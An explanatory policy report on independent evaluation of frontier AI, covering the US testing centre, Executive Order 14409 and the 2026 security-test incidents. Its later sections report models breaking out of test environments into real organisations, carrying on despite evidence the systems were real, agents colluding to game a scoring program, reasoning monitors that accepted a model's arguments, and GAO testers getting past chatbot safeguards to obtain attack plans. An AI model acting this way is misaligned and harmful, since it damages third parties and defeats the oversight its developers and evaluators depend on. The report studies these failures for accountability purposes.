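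Rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors and began charging borrowers around 1970. A common explanation for the change is that photocopiers let investors share a ratings book without paying for it. Once borrowers were paying, they could shop around for ratings. A bank selling a new mortgage pool, for example, could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous.

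Paying evaluators other than by their clients has drawbacks too. If investors pay, the results may stay private, and investors who already own a bond don't want to see it downgraded. Government funding exposes an evaluator to budget cuts and political pressure. Congress has mostly kept client payment and tried to limit the harm it causes. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had a committee of independent directors hire the auditor, restricted consulting for audit clients and created a public board to inspect auditors, who had previously regulated themselves. By 2008 many of the companies and others GAO consulted thought that audits had improved, and some credited the Act, though some of those consulted were the auditors' own clients and may not be the best judges.

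In 2010 the Senate voted to go further on ratings by creating a board that would assign a rating agency to each new structured security. Issuers would still pay for the rating but could no longer choose the agency. The final Dodd-Frank Act called for a study first. The SEC delivered it in December 2012, and no such board followed.

New competitors don't remove the conflict either. In January 2025, SEC examiners reported that a senior employee with a sales role at one small agency had discussed the need to change many ratings with an analyst, and that the agency then called an unscheduled meeting to act on them. The agency denied that this was an attempt to influence the ratings but tightened its rules. Examiners had earlier criticised a small agency for rewarding analysts for speed regardless of quality. A small agency that needs to win business may face more pressure from clients than a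 large one with thousands of them.

### What carries over to AI

People who propose AI audits often look to finance for a model. In 2022 the AI researcher Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three colleagues compared audits in finance, environmental protection and health care. They concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold AI developers to account, and that much depended on the design of the institutions around them. Some state legislators have proposed registering AI auditors, as regulators already do with accounting firms and rating agencies. The history of the rating agencies is a reason for caution, because official recognition gave three companies a valuable status long before anyone systematically checked their results.

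Competition among evaluators can also encourage leniency, as it did in credit ratings. Companies could easily change raters in structured finance, where each deal was separate, and new agencies grew fastest there. AI evaluation resembles that market more than the one for corporate bonds, because developers release new models every few months and could use a different evaluator each time. Easy switching helps new evaluators get established and makes it simpler to replace one that fails. But before 2008, issuers of mortgage securities used the same freedom to seek generous ratings. AI developers could do the same, since they generally decide which outsiders test a model before its release. Having somebody else assign the evaluator, as the Senate proposed for ratings, would keep the benefit of several evaluators and prevent developers from picking the most lenient.

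The comparison with auditing is weakest on what evaluators measure. Accountants share detailed rules on matters such as when to count a sale as income. Firms disagree about hard cases, but an auditor who took over from Andersen in April 2002 could apply the same rules to the same books. AI evaluators have no such shared rules for dangerous capabilities. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, and Anthropic struggled to apply its own biological threshold. A replacement evaluator might therefore reach a different answer from the first even if neither had made an error, and a developer could plausibly defend whichever answer it preferred.

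Rating agencies use different methods, but within several years anyone can compare them by counting how many of the bonds each rated AAA defaulted. Evaluators of catastrophic AI risks mostly try to anticipate events that have not happened and that good safeguards would prevent, so they have no comparable record. They can build one on smaller matters, such as how often outsiders break safeguards that had passed their tests. Until they do, customers and regulators will have to judge them largely by their methods and independence, which are much easier to imitate than a good record.

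## The United States government's AI testing centre

The US government's AI testing centre takes no fees from the companies whose models it tests, so it avoids the conflict of interest that auditors and rating agencies faced. But it depends on the government of the day. No law establishes the centre, and in 2026 officials dismissed its director and stopped its public reports without needing a vote in Congress. Other bodies could take over some of the work, but part of it requires American security clearances and legal authority.

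### Three names in three years

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes all three as technical government bodies with no regulatory powers. Their main job was to evaluate advanced models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also did research, worked on standards and helped governments cooperate. The American institute was part of NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department. In 2024 it had about a dozen staff and $10 million, while the British one had dozens of researchers and about £100 million.

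Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a shift in emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. By October 2026 the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

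The centre has been renamed, but its budget has changed less. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, November 2026) puts this at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies a British budget of around $80 million.

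### What it tested

The centre signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year it worked with the British institute to test OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them. In 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It needed no agreement for that, because anyone can download DeepSeek's weights.

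On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would also hand over new models for security testing before releasing them. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* reports that the administration wanted the centre to examine models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need this access because a model's refusal shows little about what it could do for someone who got past its safeguards. But all of these agreements were voluntary, and the centre could not compel a company to provide such access.

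### The disruption of 2026

In April the administration hired a new director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the head of NIST has since also been acting director. Reuters checked the Commerce Department's website and reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) that the department had removed its announcement about the three companies within a week of posting it. The centre also stopped publishing its assessments of models, and in August Congress began asking why.

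Most explanations for these events come from unnamed sources. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing while agencies carried out a new executive order. The Journal also reported, in the same article, which the Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, that the centre was still testing models internally and that the White House had ordered the removal of the May announcement. Some officials linked the April dismissal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, where the dismissed director had once worked.

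In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. According to the Reuters story on CNA, a senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

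These accounts are consistent with one another, and outsiders can see that publication has ended. But different reporters may have spoken to some of the same people, and none of the accounts alleges that the White House changed a test result.

### Executive Order 14409

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave security agencies the leading role in testing.

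1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyber operations. They also set the threshold at which it becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development meets that threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting several other officials, including the National Cyber Director.
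3. If the model meets it, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, with the aim of improving the security of critical infrastructure such as power grids.

Under the order, the 30 days precede a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The government could therefore see a model considerably earlier than the public does. The order does not authorise agencies to require a licence or permission for any release.

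An earlier draft of the order would have allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The order never names the testing centre, and it mentions NIST's director only as the person through whom the Commerce Secretary takes part in consultations. Some officials complained to the Wall Street Journal that the order assigned a new group work the centre was already doing.

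However, the order covers only cyber capabilities, while the centre also studied biological weapons and other threats. A model that could help someone make a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. If the centre's tests lost support, the new classified process would not replace the tests for these non-cyber threats.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they met the 1 August deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on 4 August that the White House would brief companies that day and that people expected the framework to resemble evaluations already under way. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still confidential. Neither the government nor the companies had to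 publish results or say whether a company had taken part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and later sued, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which totalled 60 pages. The government's index lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One of the three exemptions the government cited for that document protects classified information. TecnoAndroid had earlier reported that only parts of the process, such as the tests, were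 classified and that the framework was not. As of early November, the government had not published the framework.

Some of this secrecy is defensible. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the framework mainly gives the government early notice of new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private, and that no test can yet certify a model as safe. Secret test questions also stay out of training data, unlike those in SWE-bench Verified.

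There is less reason to keep secret the rules on who takes part and what happens to the results. A company that was not at the briefing cannot easily decide whether to join a scheme whose rules it has not read. If a model causes harm after release, outsiders cannot tell whether the government tested it badly or never tested it.

### Who took over each job

| Job | Main bodies doing it in late 2026 | Main weakness |
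|---|---|---|
| Classified cyber tests | NSA and its partner agencies, with some role for the centre | Nobody outside government can check the tests |
| Public reports on models | UK AI Security Institute; GAO to a small extent | Neither can compel developers to share unreleased models |
| Guidelines and measurement standards | NIST | It belongs to the same department as the centre |

Classified testing is the hardest job to move elsewhere. It needs secure facilities and staff with American clearances, and only the NSA's director can designate a model under the order. The British institute can test the same model's hacking skills but cannot designate it. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who has introduced a bill to make government reviews mandatory, says private evaluators lack the capacity and clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews,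 CISA Resources*.

The NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so the process has no independent check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding one. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. These centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they take no money from AI developers. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which are now secret or do not exist. The research centres might well catch technical mistakes, but they would be less useful against political pressure because they rely on contracts from the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of.

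Public reporting was easier to replace. The UK AI Security Institute kept publishing findings on American models during 2026. It already had staff, experience and working relationships with the companies, so nobody had to build a new organisation after the American centre stopped reporting publicly. Altman said in September that working closely with the institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models grew more capable.

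Another public report, from GAO, described secret tests of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO staff tried to plan a bombing with two of the systems and an attack on the electrical grid with the other two. All four systems resisted at first, but the investigators got past the safeguards and obtained usable information from each in under 12 hours. Experts judged the plans largely viable.

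GAO works for Congress, so the White House cannot tell it to stop publishing, but its tests were much narrower than the centre's. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that GAO ran only four tests, one for each system, and that such work is unusual for it. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* adds that GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to compare the companies. GAO also tested products already on the market, so the public already had access to a model by the time GAO could show that a safeguard had failed. GAO published the results in November, several months after the tests.

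Work on guidelines and standards seems to have suffered least. NIST's main page on the subject, *Super intelligence*, still listed testing, guidelines and standards among the agency's activities after a revision on 30 September. Other governments could also continue some of this work through the international network, whose advice to evaluators remains available whatever the US government does. That advice would have less influence on American agencies and companies without NIST's support.

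### Is overlap between institutes wasteful?

According to Araujo and colleagues, critics complained that the first safety institutes duplicated the work of existing organisations, especially standards bodies. The institutes may also have duplicated each other's work. In 2024 the British and American institutes were both studying the same two models, even though skilled evaluators are scarce.

The events of 2026 support Landau's defence of duplication. When the United States government stopped publishing, Britain could already do the work and carried on. Britain funds its institute for its own reasons, so a decision in Washington did not affect the institute's budget or director. If Britain had studied only biological risks and America only cyber risks, they would have saved some money in 2024 but left a gap in public knowledge of cyber risks two years later.

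The two institutes are less independent of each other than they look. Both rely on the same few companies to share unreleased models voluntarily. If OpenAI or Anthropic stopped sharing models before release, neither institute could force it to continue. Both can also use Inspect, so a flaw in it could affect both institutes' tests.

The American order could also make British access less secure, because the US government now helps choose which trusted partners see a covered model early. The order does not say whether a foreign institute could be a trusted partner. TecnoAndroid mentions a claim that OpenAI privately agreed to limit its most advanced models to partners chosen by the US government. If that is true and other companies follow, Britain might need American approval to test the most advanced models. Britain would then be a poor backup for testing during a dispute with Washington,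 when the public would most need one.

Overlap inside the American government could also be useful, because the centre and the NSA could test the same model separately and compare results. But the order requires the NSA's director to consult the National Cyber Director, Cairncross, and the president's science adviser, Kratsios. If the centre's senior officials report to the same two men, one instruction from the White House could influence both sets of tests, a common-cause failure that even entirely different testing methods would not prevent.

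### Less independence or more influence?

Critics fear that White House control will let officials soften or hide findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, also told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter, which favours secrecy and draws attention away from privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

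Others think the centre might get more money and more influence over decisions if it were closer to the president. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. The argument has some force, because officials can ignore even an excellent report from a small civilian office with no legal powers. Security agencies also have information about foreign hackers that would help the centre design realistic tests.

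So far there is more evidence of lost independence than of gained influence. The centre has stopped publishing and has lost two directors, and in November the Associated Press still reported its budget as $10 million. A national security memo from early June mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but left the centre out. If closer ties do bring influence, early signs would include a larger budget and a defined role in the NSA's process. Publishing again would also answer some of the critics, because outsiders could once more compare the centre's findings with British ones.

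The administration's agreement with six technology companies adds to the uncertainty. It relies on internal teams and on external auditors that the companies will hire by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked the Associated Press what role was left for government testing if companies were setting up their own evaluations and hiring outsiders.

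OpenAI has argued for giving the centre more resources and responsibilities. Its support is stronger evidence that the centre's tests were useful to developers than that they were strict. Araujo and colleagues record an older worry that close ties with industry could affect the institutes' impartiality. OpenAI may also prefer a civilian centre it has worked with for years to security agencies that could delay a release.

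### Bills to put the centre into law

In most of the earlier cases, people struggled to change a rule or a test once others depended on it. The centre had the opposite problem, because it began as an administrative decision and later administrative decisions could change it quickly. Pierson's point that institutions are often deliberately hard to change suggests establishing the centre by statute as an obvious remedy.

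On 25 June 2026, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to do this. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote the bill, which would give the centre a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would also authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, about a quarter of the British institute's current budget.

Obernolte himself called the sum "insufficient". He proposed raising it to $100 million a year, more than the British figure, and removing the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. He withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew how much money or how many experts the centre would need. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

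A statute would make the centre harder to abolish or neglect. It would protect public reporting less unless it also required the centre to publish its assessments, except for dangerous details, or gave its director a fixed term. Legislators would also need to define the centre's duties broadly enough to let it change its tests.

Obernolte is also working with Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, on a wider draft that would give the centre legal status and limit state AI laws. This could win support from companies that want a single national rule, but it ties a fairly uncontroversial proposal to a much more disputed one. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO tests and is due to lead the Senate's homeland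 security committee, has promised that one of its first hearings will examine AI risks.

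## Outside evaluators and the security-test incidents of 2026

The American testing centre keeps its findings private, so people who want independent evidence about a new AI model depend on other governments' institutes and a small group of private evaluators. In 2026 one of these evaluators, a start-up called Irregular, mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. Models from four developers broke into real organisations' systems during its tests. Much of the work that followed went to evaluators the developers already knew.

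### Who the evaluators are

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* estimates that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Far fewer can test the newest models' hacking skills. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, which relays a CNBC report, quotes an executive at another AI start-up who counted Irregular, METR and Apollo Research among the few with the necessary expertise.

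| Evaluator | Kind of organisation | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Measures what AI agents can do and reviews developers' safety reports |
| Apollo Research | Public-benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose | Tests whether models behave as their developers intend |
| Redwood Research | Nonprofit | Studies how people could lose control of AI systems |
| Irregular | Company with private investors | Tests models' hacking skills in simulated networks |
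| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Tests models' abilities in biology |

Irregular, founded in 2023 and based in Tel Aviv, has about 35 employees and has raised $80 million from Sequoia and Redpoint Ventures. It calls the developers its customers, so its position resembles that of an auditor paid by the companies it audits.

METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it depends on them in other ways. Companies provide some of the computing power for free when METR uses their products, and some give it access to unreleased models. METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also works in a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and some of its evaluators have close personal relationships with people at the companies. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British firm that assesses safety-critical systems, told NPR that anyone with enough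 expertise has probably come into contact with the developers.

Developers decide which outsiders see an unreleased model, and for how long. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then received only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions evaluators need, says an independent evaluation often takes at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also evaluates models, said outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

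Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator who refuses a rushed job gives up access, and the developer can ask someone else or go ahead without an outside test. AEF-1 could help if enough evaluators adopted it and refused to work on worse terms, because a developer would then be unable to find a quicker evaluator. SecureBio's experience suggests that the standard has so far exposed short deadlines but not prevented them.

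### Models that reached real organisations

In a common kind of security test, the evaluator builds a simulated company network, hides a piece of information in it and tells the model to break in and find it. Developers switch off some of the model's usual safeguards for these tests, so public safety depends heavily on keeping the model inside the simulation.

Containment failed in three different ways during 2026.

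| Developer | Who hosted the test | How containment failed | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Irregular | Internet connection left open by mistake | Four incidents, the earliest in January |
| OpenAI | Irregular | Same | Break-in at one real website |
| Meta | Irregular | Same | Break-in at one outside service |
| Google | Irregular | Same | Break-ins at three companies in May |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute | Internet access allowed on purpose, with unclear limits on its use | 19 events outside the scope of the test |
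| OpenAI | OpenAI | Models got round the controls | Break-ins at Hugging Face and in OpenAI's own research systems |

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic responded by reviewing its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported finding six test runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude gained access to real organisations. One model published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. Another took data from a real company that shared its name with the fictional target.

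All three incidents in that first report happened in or through Irregular's test environment, but Anthropic was also involved. It says it regularly runs such tests before a release, and its own prompt told Claude that there was no internet access. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies and said that either could have caught the mistake by checking the connection or reading the records more thoroughly.

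Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said Irregular had told it about the break-in (Maundrill, 2026, *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*). Google confirmed its case only in September. Irregular then said all four companies' disclosures concerned the same issue (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

### One fault in four companies' tests

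Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google are competitors that train their own models and make their own safety decisions, but their outside security tests all depended on one supplier's settings. This led to a common-cause failure. The fault affected the safety of the tests but probably had little effect on the scores, since the models left the simulation in very few runs. A scoring error in the same environment could have misled all four companies about their models' hacking skills.

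Irregular describes the fault more narrowly than Anthropic does. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the problem to a single test scenario whose made-up company name happened to match a real web address. That fits OpenAI's case and one of Anthropic's. But Anthropic's first three incidents involved three different scenarios, and only one had a matching name. The fault common to all three was the open connection, so choosing names more carefully would have prevented only some of the break-ins.

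Nobody noticed the behaviour for at least six months. Irregular says it occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. The company runs thousands of simulations before a typical release and usually has 48 to 72 hours to finish. Anthropic had mostly reviewed samples of its test records after the tests. A reviewer who read a random 1 per cent of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have had about a 6 per cent chance of seeing any of the six bad ones. Ordinary security software was little help, because a model doing what a hacking test requires already looks like an attacker.

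OpenAI's public disclosure of its own failure finally exposed the fault. Anthropic began its review two days after that disclosure, found the three incidents by the following day and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not detected anything. Having several developers therefore did provide redundancy, but only because one of them had published an embarrassing report.

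The public learned about Irregular's part more slowly. On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the company would not say whether other customers were affected. Irregular later said it had told the relevant developers in late July. It said it timed its report out of respect for its customers' own disclosures. For seven weeks outsiders could not tell how many companies shared the fault, though a supplier has good reasons to let customers speak first. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that the eventual report contained "a lot of marketing spin".

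The British institute would not have been a fault-free replacement for Irregular that summer. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute had deliberately connected its test to the internet so that models could download tools, but had not clearly told them what else they could do there. Two of the 19 events involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. The institute's monitoring worked better, detecting unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. METR (2026) said at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

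### Was it only a supplier's mistake?

Constantin argues that a single misconfigured environment is evidence about supplier management, whereas four laboratories separately losing control of their models would have been evidence about the models' capabilities. Anthropic at first took a similar view, calling its incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. Its models had written in their reasoning that they believed the real systems were part of the exercise.

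Anthropic later withdrew much of that defence. In a longer assessment, it reran the models from points in the original records and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what Claude Mythos 5 did, although it made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had said they believed.

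In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models always said first that the environment was simulated, which was true this time.

The same study found another shared fault, this one between a model and the program supervising it. Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a test. These would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's arguments that nothing real was at stake. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

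The break-ins would not have happened without Irregular's mistake, and Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its own cases. But a more careful model would have stopped once it was on the real internet, so correcting Irregular's mistake solves only part of the problem.

### Who did the work afterwards

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and restarted the internal ones after a brief pause. By 31 August, less than six weeks after the stop, it had also resumed external tests of unreleased models, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

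Outside partners must now accept certain conditions before testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards. Before each evaluation, they should verify that the environment is isolated and have the model look for weaknesses in it under close supervision. They should also check that the task is solvable, since a model that can't reach its target may look elsewhere. They must state in the prompts what is off limits and use a monitor that ends any run that goes outside those limits. Anthropic can still agree to internet access where a test needs it.

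These precautions address the faults that caused the incidents. They also mean a developer is setting conditions for the people who check its models. A new evaluator with five employees will find it harder than Irregular to afford continuous monitoring and repeated security trials.

| Task after the incidents | Who took it on | New or familiar? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's outside security tests | Irregular remains a partner | Familiar |
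| Anthropic's outside security tests | Anthropic's announcement did not name the partners | Unclear |
| Study of the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident | METR and Redwood | Familiar |
| Independent investigation of Anthropic's incidents | METR | Familiar |
| Evaluators embedded at Anthropic | Accenture, a consulting firm | New as an embedded evaluator, but already a business partner |
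| External auditors under the White House accord | Each company is to engage its own | Open |

OpenAI said within a week of hearing about the fault that it would continue its partnership with Irregular. There are sensible reasons to stay, since Irregular could repair the settings quickly, few rivals have comparable skills, and a new supplier would have to build its own simulations and test older models for comparison. Nobody has shown that a better supplier was available, so the decision does not meet Liebowitz and Margolis's definition of lock-in. But the case shows how hard switching suppliers would be if Irregular could not repair the fault.

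OpenAI also brought in outsiders to study the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI (2026) said the security firm CrowdStrike was helping it check what the models had done inside the two companies' networks, while METR and Redwood assessed the models' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unauthorised message board, and that agents had worked together for days to trick the program that scored their test.

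The report carries the names of both METR and Redwood, but it is a single check by one team, which worked on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra worked for METR, and Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, joined them under a contract with METR. Greenblatt (2026) noted in his own summary that OpenAI had defined which days counted as the incident. OpenAI could also remove text, though the report states that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to the conclusions. The team had far more access than outsiders usually get, and its findings were not flattering to OpenAI.

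METR wants considerably more access for a full investigation. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, see complete records or test environments, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closer to this. It gives METR records from beyond the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. Its first term is eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR thinks necessary.

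METR already knew both companies. It had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and had reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work (METR, 2026). That experience helped it start quickly. But one nonprofit now investigates two of the leading developers while relying on both for access to future models. If METR lost its independence or suffered a serious security breach, both investigations would be affected. Attackers stole one of its access keys in March, though METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

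### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September, Anthropic announced that evaluators from Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. NPR described this as the first arrangement of its kind in the field. Sam Altman has said he is interested in doing the same at OpenAI. Embedded evaluators can see how a company makes decisions before a release, unlike outside evaluators who are given a finished model for four days.

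Accenture is the clearest example of a newcomer taking on work after the incidents, but it also promotes Anthropic's products to other firms under a separate business relationship. The companies' press releases did not mention this possible conflict of interest. Congress restricted a similar combination for financial auditors after Enron. People who work beside a developer's staff for months may also come to see problems as the staff do. Rotating the evaluators and letting them publish without the developer's approval would reduce this danger.

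On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House accord. They voluntarily pledged to monitor what their AI systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices.

Six large customers could attract new firms to the field, which is more than any earlier pledge has offered, but they could also all hire the same few firms. The term "auditor or evaluator" covers very different jobs. A consulting firm can check whether a company followed its own safety procedures, much as an accountant checks financial controls. Finding out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes specialist skills that few firms have.

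### What can outside testing establish?

Britain's AI Security Institute judged early on that the science was too young for outside evaluations to certify a model as safe. Its article *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described them as a snapshot of a system's abilities and weaknesses that gives developers a reason to improve safety. The institute has since added a note about its change of name but left the judgement unchanged. It has not clearly reversed that view, and the events of 2026 gave it little reason to do so.

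According to the institute's own timetable, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks once staff have checked the results and written a report. Testing with more human effort takes one to two weeks, and the deepest assessments take several weeks. A visit of four business days therefore leaves little time for anything beyond automated tests, and the institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from those alone.

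Testing is difficult for reasons other than time. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results are informative about a model outside the test's particular settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that testing systems of several interacting agents adds more sources of variation, and called the result "a mess". Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that testers are losing the ability to evaluate them when the models think nobody is watching.

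Anthropic's experience supports the pessimists. Its pre-release tests had not revealed how badly its models could behave, partly because none included a security exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted limits. Anthropic has now added such a test but expects that other gaps remain.

Outside tests can still settle narrower questions. A successful demonstration shows that a model can do something dangerous, but a failed attempt may only mean that the tester ran out of time or ideas. Mallen also thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks to pursue any very long-term goal. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, considers evaluation results among the best safety evidence the industry has. These views are consistent with the institute's position, since test results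 can be useful evidence without being nearly strong enough to certify a model as safe.

### Accreditation and a clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new federal clearinghouse that would change who chooses and pays AI evaluators. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, oversee them, and assign one to each job. Developers who opted in would fund the system through fees. The clearinghouse would also help new auditing firms find funding.

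If a clearinghouse assigns evaluators, developers can't choose lenient ones. Suppose four evaluators would approve a borderline model with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. A developer who knows their reputations hires the first and has a 90 per cent chance of approval. If the clearinghouse picks at random, the chance falls to 60 per cent, and strict evaluators no longer lose work for being strict.

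On the same numbers, an opt-in system may struggle, because a developer with a doubtful model would be giving up a 90 per cent chance for a 60 per cent one. It would have good reason to stay out unless customers, insurers or the law required it to take part. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluation and specify how extensive it must be. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* favours a marketplace that would reward assurance firms for rigour and connect them with customers. A marketplace would probably bring in newcomers faster, but competition for clients encouraged lenient credit ratings, and the marketplace would need a way to measure rigour before rewarding it.

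Accreditation could also entrench the first evaluators. The few organisations that have already tested unreleased models would qualify most easily, and their methods would probably influence the standards. Developers would prefer accredited firms, so newcomers would struggle to get the experience they needed for accreditation. Official recognition similarly favoured the largest credit-rating agencies.

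The clearinghouse's funding for newcomers addresses part of this objection. The clearinghouse could address more of it by assigning a new evaluator and an established one to the same model, which would give the newcomer experience and produce two results to compare. Accreditation that expired after a few years would be harder to turn into a permanent privilege. Rejecting public accreditation would not keep the field open, because Anthropic's conditions for outside partners already work as a private form of accreditation.

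Political control is a harder problem for the proposal. The Federation wants private auditors to do the testing because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. But a federal clearinghouse would decide who could work as an auditor and who got each job. An administration that controlled the clearinghouse could influence every assessment at once, as the White House may now be able to do with the government's own tests.

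The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. It points to a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. After an accident, an AI company might cite an accredited auditor's certificate in its defence, even if the auditor had never examined the relevant danger.

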